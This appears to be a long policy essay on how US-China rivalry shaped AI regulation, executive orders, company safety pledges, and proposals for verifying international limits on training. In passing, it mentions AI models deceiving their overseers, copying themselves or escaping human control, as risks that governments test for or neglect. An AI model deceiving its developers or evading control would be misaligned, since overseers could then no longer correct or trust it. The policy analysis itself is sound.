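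Baidu had to wait roughly six months to release ERNIE Bot to the public, according to research cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The approval process then became quicker. Regulators approved more than 40 models in the first six months of the process, and companies had registered 346 services by March 2025. Abiri reports that most leading models passed within weeks once the documents followed a standard form.

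Chinese companies, unlike American ones, need government approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. That would still be true if SB 53 were copied across the country, so it is wrong to say that American companies struggle with rules while Chinese ones do as they please.

But the Chinese rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without passing the assessment. The rules also deal more with what a model may output than with whether people can control it. China's example therefore supports rules on release better than it supports limits on training. A cap on research or a 90-day wait in the United States would restrict American developers in a way that these Chinese rules do not restrict Chinese ones.

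### How small costs could add up

The best argument against regulation is that the delays from separate rules add up. In 2025 all 50 US states considered bills on AI, and 38 adopted about 100 measures. Most didn't concern frontier models, but companies still had to work out which ones applied to them. If three states each required a 30-day review, a company would lose 30 days if they accepted one another's tests, but 90 if each required its own test after the previous one had finished.

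A single federal law could prevent this, which is one reason the Senate draft would override state laws. Amodei's plan would leave states and courts free to demand more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states must stay free to go further on frontier AI, but sees room for national rules on matters such as labeling, deepfakes and child safety. Amodei's approach guards against a weak federal law but creates more uncertainty, since a company could comply with federal law and still face a stricter rule in California or a jury in any state.

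Uncertainty about the law can delay a company even when no regulator does. A clear rule that adds a two-week delay may do less harm than a vague duty to avoid "unreasonable" risk, because lawyers who cannot tell what a court will decide may advise the company to wait. But precise rules about AI soon go out of date, which makes the choice difficult for legislators.

Small companies suffer more because much of the cost is fixed. Four compliance officers at $500,000 each would cost $2 million, a tenth of revenue for a company that earns $20 million. SB 53 avoids most of this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $20 million in revenue could not afford to train a frontier model anyway, so the threshold protects start-ups without exempting the leading AI developers.

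Europe's experience shows that broader rules can do real damage. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018 and applied to companies of all sizes. The economist Rebecca Janßen and her colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared afterward and that the number of new apps fell by half. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that such rules burden small companies but blames Europe's technology gap mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. Europe had failed to produce a Google or an Amazon long before 2018, which supports her view, but the law may still have widened the gap.

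European rules have also delayed the use of AI more than its invention. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but in the EU only in March 2025, after a dispute with privacy regulators over training on people's posts. Meta's engineers in California kept working during those 18 months. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it. If they are right, rules that keep hospitals and small businesses from adopting AI could hurt a country more than rules for the few companies developing the most advanced AI.

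## How rivalry has changed which risks governments and companies act on

American AI policy changed sharply in January 2025 and again, less sharply, in June 2026. Both times, President Trump wrote about keeping the American lead in AI. The orders, plans and company policies from these years show which dangers got more attention and which got less. They are weaker evidence of why attention shifted, because people who wanted fewer rules for other reasons could also cite competition with China.

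### American priorities from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) addressed a wide range of the dangers that people associate with AI. Its eight principles for federal policy covered safety, workers, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy, among other subjects. Biden also had competition in mind, since he wrote that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead". But he told agencies to promote safety measures abroad, even among America's competitors.

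Developers of the largest models had the strictest duties. A company had to inform the government if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. It also had to describe how it protected the model's weights from theft and report its test results on whether the model could help with biological weapons or hacking, or could copy itself. Biden's definition of a potentially dangerous model included one that could evade human control by deception. Congress had passed no AI safety law, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

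Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told agencies to find and undo anything done under the revoked order that might hinder this policy. The only fault in AI systems he mentioned was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

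The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later measured how far DeepSeek lagged behind American companies. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden dangers in foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Much of the institute's work on misuse therefore continued under the new name.

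The AI Action Plan followed in July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, Trump wrote in the preamble that national security required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), covers more risks than that phrase suggests. The table compares it with Biden's order and with the order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026.

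| Risk | Biden's order, October 2023 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Prevent discrimination in hiring, housing, health care and justice | Buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias" | Not covered |
| Jobs | Give workers a say, limit surveillance at work, adapt training | Study job losses and pay for rapid retraining | Not covered |
| Misuse | Make companies report tests for biological, cyber and other dangers | Evaluate models for security risks and screen orders for synthetic DNA | Test models' hacking abilities, if developers agree |
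| Theft of models | Make companies report how they protect weights | Help companies guard against hackers and disloyal employees | Protect American intellectual property from adversaries |
| Loss of control | Count deception of overseers as a danger and report tests for self-copying | Fund research on understanding and controlling models | Not covered |

The government's approach to bias changed most. Biden worried that software used by employers or landlords might discriminate against people, while the Action Plan focused more on chatbots that might give politically slanted answers. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guidance on AI risks. CAISI was to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

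The plan still addressed job losses but dropped Biden's support for collective bargaining. It proposed a research center in the Labor Department to study how AI affected workers. It also called for a "try-first" culture in American industry, which could lead some workers to lose their jobs sooner.

The reporting duty that covered loss of control is gone, but a research program now addresses the risk. The plan acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it assigns the military's advanced research agency to work on the problem because, it says, unpredictable models are hard to use in defense. Rivalry can therefore help fund safety research, at least where generals and safety researchers want the same thing. But a general may be content with a model that behaves predictably in battle, while someone worried about superintelligence also wants to know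 what the model would do if nobody could switch it off.

### The attempts to block state laws

Trump could revoke an earlier president's order on his own, but not a state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill. Many Republicans shared the fear of China but did not want Congress to override state laws that protected children and artists. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

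Trump then tried to achieve part of this himself by signing *Executive Order 14365* (Federal Register, 2025) in December 2025. He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had passed them.

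Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. Some of the strongest objections from voters and Republican governors had been about these subjects.

The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging the law. The law matters to the contest with China only if the cost of complying with many such laws slows the leading AI companies.

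### An order postponed and then signed

By spring 2026 officials were more worried about hacking. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of debate inside the administration between people alarmed by what new models could do to computer networks and people who wanted to avoid regulation. The White House prepared an order that would let companies volunteer their models for government testing, and invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

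Trump canceled the signing of an AI executive order about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air, Lawfare reports. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as adding that the order "could have been a blocker". But *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading him not to sign, although much of his own political movement favors regulating AI.

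Twelve days later, Trump signed an order without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the draft Trump had shelved. China had not fallen behind in those twelve days, so the US lead cannot explain both decisions unless Trump changed his mind about how much a voluntary test would harm that lead.

Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government helps to choose those partners, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as needing such help. It expressly rules out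 a mandatory license, and the White House later said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be government overreach (Fortune, 2026).

Only hacking ability brings a model under the order, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The public also has little way to judge the tests. The administration finished the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

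Federal policy had thus returned to testing frontier models before release, but the tests were voluntary and covered fewer dangers than in 2023. When the White House banned two of Anthropic's models that June, it showed it would still compel companies if it feared a cyberattack enough.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance told governments in Paris to worry less about safety. The institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

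The institute's name changed more than its work did. Kyle said the work would stay the same, and the institute has continued to study loss of control, including in its 2026 investigation of Claude Mythos 5. The British government also wanted American investment and good relations with Trump, so the timing of the change suggests that it was deferring to the United States at least as much as it was worried about China.

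European Union officials spoke less about security than about competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of burdensome rules. In the week of Vance's speech, the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In April 2025 it published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, and that November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months.

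The Commission did not propose to drop the rules for the most powerful models. The code of practice it endorsed in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Concern about competition therefore delayed protections against unfair decisions more than protections against catastrophe. Europe's strongest competitor was the United States, which suggests that a government can feel this pressure even when an ally is ahead.

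### Whether China feels the same pressure

Chinese regulators have also softened rules to help their companies. Their April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made developers guarantee that training data was accurate. The final version that July required only effective steps to improve its accuracy, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. The government included a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, preferring narrower rules. Abiri therefore treats China as a second example of competition limiting regulation, rather than as the reason other countries cannot regulate.

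China shares the American fear of spies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. Sihao Huang, who studies AI policy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that engineers in Shenzhen were anxious to catch up with the Americans and that the idea of "winning" the technology race strongly motivated their government.

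But Chinese officials did not demote loss of control the way American officials did. The second version of China's national framework for AI safety, published in September 2025, discusses AI that escapes human control. Guidance is easy to publish, so the framework does not prove that Chinese developers take more care, but it does show that a government can pursue leadership in AI without dropping the subject. Censorship is on the Chinese list because the party fears what chatbots might say about it, and it would be there even if no other country had AI.

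### How companies use the argument

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and made them liable if they failed to take reasonable care. A website financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky ways. The campaign may have influenced him, but his explanation does not show that the warning about China did.

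OpenAI used the argument more widely in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on the Action Plan. In its submission, it warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including proposals to build data centers faster, buy more AI for the government, and let developers train on copyrighted work.

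Some of these proposals are relevant to competition with China. A Chinese developer that ignores copyright has more data to train on than an American one that must pay for each book. But OpenAI would have wanted cheaper data and more government customers even without Chinese competition. When a company cites the same threat to support everything it wants, that argument doesn't help officials decide which requests would help the United States compete.

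OpenAI had made such claims before. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

Transformer's history draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which uses advertisements, testimony, lobbying documents, government appointments and contracts to trace the story of a race with China from 2017 onward. They find that companies used the story to obtain different things. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. Facebook's parent company, Meta, funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements warning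 that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to protect its competitive edge. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world, including China.

This method is good at showing who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but less good at showing that the argument changed a decision, because it follows campaigns that mentioned China without comparing them with similar campaigns that didn't. Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported several of the organizations behind Biden's export controls. Transformer discloses this and criticizes those organizations too, which makes that part of its account more credible.

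The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The 99-to-1 Senate vote shows that invoking China does not always work.

Companies have also used this argument in elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates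 who favor AI safeguards.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have also revised their own rules. In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited rivalry between states to explain the change, describing a global competition for AI leadership in which "democracies should lead in AI development". Google also sells cloud computing to governments, and by then several of its competitors were working with the military.

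OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 says the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024. The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's safeguards protect hardly anyone.

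Clauses like this can lead to a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards one after another for fear of being overtaken. Suppose five companies would each relax their safeguards only if another company did so first. All five stay careful until a sixth releases an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, and then they may all relax theirs. A careless American start-up would trigger the clause just as a Chinese company would.

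In February 2026 Anthropic went further. It had promised since 2023 to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but it now dropped the promise to do this alone. It also separated the steps it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take. In its announcement, Anthropic explained that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had acted slowly and come to care more about competitiveness. It added that some planned safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the best-equipped states, were probably beyond any single company.

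Anthropic said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself while competitors pressed ahead. The company still intended to consider a delay if it was both leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

The competitors Kaplan had in mind were at least partly American. Huang likewise thought that engineers at Google DeepMind worried much less about Baidu or Alibaba than about Anthropic and OpenAI. Competition with China affected Anthropic's decision more indirectly, by helping to persuade Washington not to pass rules that would have bound every American company. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. A company can therefore still show restraint after giving up a promise to do so, but outsiders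 can no longer count on it. In November the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

### What would have changed without China

One way to test the influence of rivalry is to look for times when policy changed but the rivalry did not. The best example is January 2025, when Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI. Biden's advisers wanted to beat China as much as Trump's did, but they responded with chip controls and reporting duties, while Trump's responded with deregulation. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 to argue that the repeal was right, but R1 came out six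 months after that promise. Ideology and a general dislike of regulation explain the repeal well enough without rivalry with China.

They explain even better why the Action Plan removed references to diversity and climate change. The administration was removing such language throughout the government, including from programs unrelated to technology. The change seems unlikely to help an American laboratory stay ahead of a Chinese one.

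Trump also didn't need China as a reason to leave a new industry alone. The federal government chose to regulate the internet lightly in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and no other country threatened the American lead in computing. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from liability for most of what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration urged governments to avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Companies in the 2020s would presumably have opposed 50 different sets of state AI rules for commercial reasons, whatever China did.

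Chip policy is further evidence that rivalry alone did not dictate decisions. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that security experts were dismayed when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 the same summer it published a plan called "Winning the Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the later decision to allow sales of the H200 as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. Rivalry can justify either selling chips or withholding them, so the choice must depend on something else, such as which companies the president listens to.

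The case that rivalry mattered is stronger for some risks than for others, and concern about the theft and copying of models depends on having a rival who wants them. Without China, the security agencies probably would not have named six foreign companies for distillation, and the Commerce Department would have had no reason to restrict rented chips abroad. Companies would still have protected their models from one another, though probably with less help from intelligence agencies.

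The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that rivalry also narrowed American thinking about misuse. It says that in 2021 and 2022 officials shifted from asking how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI to asking how to stop China in particular. The export controls of October 2022 fit this account, but the narrowing was incomplete, at least until 2025, because Biden's executive order a year after the controls still dealt with terrorists, criminals and careless developers at home.

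Rivalry explains less of the attention to hacking. The law firm Lewis Brisbois traces the order of June 2026 to the abilities of new frontier models, and the banking industry was among those asking for action. American models had become dangerous enough to worry officials, no matter who used them. Fear of foreign hackers probably helped an administration hostile to regulation to act, because it could describe testing as defense. Biological weapons are a similar case. The Action Plan's proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA would protect Americans from a lone terrorist as much as from a rival state, and both parties could support them as a security measure.

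Rivalry seems to have acted more as a filter on these changes than as their original cause. Risks that officials could describe as foreign threats kept or gained priority. Risks to Americans from their own employers, landlords or technology companies lost priority, mostly because the new administration had never wanted to regulate them. Loss of control fits neither group well, since the danger comes from a country's own machines. It remained a subject of military research, but the rules addressing it lost most of their legal force.

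### What the 2026 midterms suggest

Voters had a chance to respond in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Talk of a race tends to draw attention away from most of these domestic worries.

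A second Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favoring safety did well, but that AI seemed to decide few votes outside a few local races and ballot measures. When a party wins by a wide margin, many of its candidates win whatever their views on AI, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected the argument about China.

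The ballot measures test opinion more directly. Voters in 10 states considered 41 measures to restrict data centers and sided against the data centers in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). If most of them had thought that each new data center was vital to national survival, they might have accepted higher bills and noisier neighborhoods. But a town bears nearly all of a data center's local burden and gains only a tiny share of any American advantage over China, so someone could vote against one nearby and hope that another state would build it. Opponents also choose where to collect signatures, so the places that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole.

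The argument may lose less influence in Washington than among voters. Members of Congress hear it from companies, generals and each other, and the Democrats who take control in January 2027 have also said they want to stay ahead of China. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But Trump would still have to sign any bill, and in May he shelved even a voluntary testing program because he thought it might endanger the US lead.

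## Whether rival states can agree on limits

If Chinese companies had to follow safety rules as strict as American ones, the American lead would be in much less danger, and governments would have less reason to choose between safety and staying ahead. By the end of November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the models its companies could build.

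### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides never held a second round under Biden. In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It was not binding, and it gave neither side a way to check the other's command systems.

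Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place that September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails at the time.

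Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue covers AI in general, but Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

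The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

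It is unclear whether the dialogue met again by November as planned. On 8 October a reporter asked for the date, and Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry suggested asking the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session of the dialogue. Five days later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next round as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a round since.

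The Shenzhen meeting produced a pledge about weapons, at least by the American account. Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two promises differ, since a small drone that picks its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xinhua mentions neither promise, and neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

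### What each government wants

The American government wants warnings and an exchange of methods, but it does not want shared limits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, before leaving for Shenzhen, said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent also said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Washington tightened its chip restrictions the week the presidents met, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw this as a test of the improved relations.

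The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, but says it is also willing to talk to the United States directly (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The UN suits Beijing because many member states want access to AI and have no advanced chips of their own to protect. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to the Chinese news site Jiemian.

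Beijing has been more specific about incidents than its official statements suggest. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks in the autumn. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss") proposes that the two governments first define a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. The last point goes beyond anything in the White House fact sheet. The account does not formally speak for the government, but it often signals what officials are thinking.

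Both governments therefore want to hear about dangerous accidents, and both say that people should stay in control. They disagree about chips and about whether other countries should have a say.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down would require each side to know that the other was not secretly continuing development, so warnings alone would not be enough. How well each side could know this would depend on what the agreement limited.

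Large training runs are hard to hide. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. The run would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days of work for a single chip. A developer could finish in a little over three months with 30,000 chips. Together with their cooling, these would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a building of that size, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and can measure the heat it gives off.

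Satellite images cannot show whether the chips in a data center are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by having each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to show that each fingerprint came from a training run it had declared.

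Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of a country's chips and inspectors checked n of them, the chance of missing it would be about

(1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of a country's chips violate the agreement and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they miss every violation is about 5 percent, whether the country has 1 million chips or 10 million. But random inspection works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if both governments trust the device that records how each chip is used. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, so they would presumably be suspicious of an American chip designed to report on its user.

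Inspectors could start the search for undeclared chips by counting what factories produce. Few plants can make advanced chips, and most are in Taiwan. China also makes its own, so inspectors would need to count the output of Chinese plants too. They would still have to search for chips that smugglers had brought in or that companies had bought before the counting began.

Outsiders cannot see when a laboratory finds a better algorithm. Suppose researchers cut the computing power a given model needs by two-thirds every year. After three years, the run that took 30,000 chips would take about 1,100 and draw 1.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital. To keep up, an agreement would have to lower its threshold every year, and inspectors would eventually have to visit universities and ordinary companies.

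| Activity to limit | Visible from outside | What inspectors could add | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building large data centers | Yes | A count of the chips | Chips spread over many small sites |
| Making advanced chips | The factories, but not their output | A count at the factory gate | Older and smuggled chips |
| Large training runs | Only heat and power use | Records kept by the chips | Undeclared chips and runs below the threshold |
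| Using AI models to do AI research | No | Samples of a company's usage records | Research mixed with ordinary work |
| Finding better algorithms | No | Interviews with researchers | Nearly everything |
| Letting weapons attack without human approval | No | A look at the software on the day | Changes made after the visit |

Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement belongs in the fourth row, so it would be much harder to verify in China than a limit on data centers. The Shenzhen pledge belongs in the last row.

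### Two agreements from 1972

In spring 1972, the Soviet Union signed two arms agreements with the United States less than seven weeks apart. It largely kept one and broke the other on an enormous scale.

The Soviet Union largely kept the agreement that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what it was doing. American analysts also used satellites to catch a violation of a treaty signed the same day, which limited missile defenses. In 1983 they spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that it had broken the treaty, but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

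Inspection later became much more intrusive. Soviet leaders had for decades rejected foreign inspectors as spies, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of medium- and shorter-range missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

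SALT limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, but satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so both countries could keep adding warheads without breaking the limits. A limit on computing power for AI might likewise lead companies to put more effort into improving their algorithms.

The other agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, banned the weapons completely but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of Biopreparat's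 directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Soviet leaders broke the Biological Weapons Convention but largely complied with SALT. The same leaders signed both agreements, so their honesty does not explain the difference. They could disguise a biological weapons program as a vaccine factory, but they had no way to hide a field of missile silos. SALT also left them with more than enough missiles, so they had less reason to cheat.

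AI resembles both cases. A large data center is more like a missile silo, while an algorithm is more like a flask of bacteria, which is small and has peaceful uses. An agreement on data centers and chips might therefore work reasonably well at first, then less well each year as algorithms improved.

The later history of the convention also suggests that resistance to inspection might come from a desire to protect commercial secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a system of inspections that diplomats had spent years drafting. American officials argued that it would expose the secrets of American drug companies without catching cheats. AI companies could make the same complaint about Chinese inspectors, with some justification, since an inspector who saw how a leading laboratory trained its models might learn enough to help China narrow the gap.

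### Why skeptics expect little

Skeptics can point out that an AI agreement would be easy to abandon. A country that had stopped training new models would still have its chips and could switch them overnight from serving customers to training, whereas replacing destroyed missiles takes years.

How much imperfect inspections matter depends on how much a short lead is worth. Suppose inspectors visited every month and had an 80 percent chance each time of detecting a forbidden run. They would need 1.25 visits on average, so a state that cheated would gain five or six weeks. Someone who thinks AI brings gradual advantages, as James Fearon does, could accept that risk. But someone who expects a few weeks' lead to decide who dominates the world would probably reject any enforceable agreement.

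The two governments also distrust each other, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Two weeks before the Washington summit, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Bessent says people are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Chinese officials have watched Washington tighten chip controls while it asks for cooperation.

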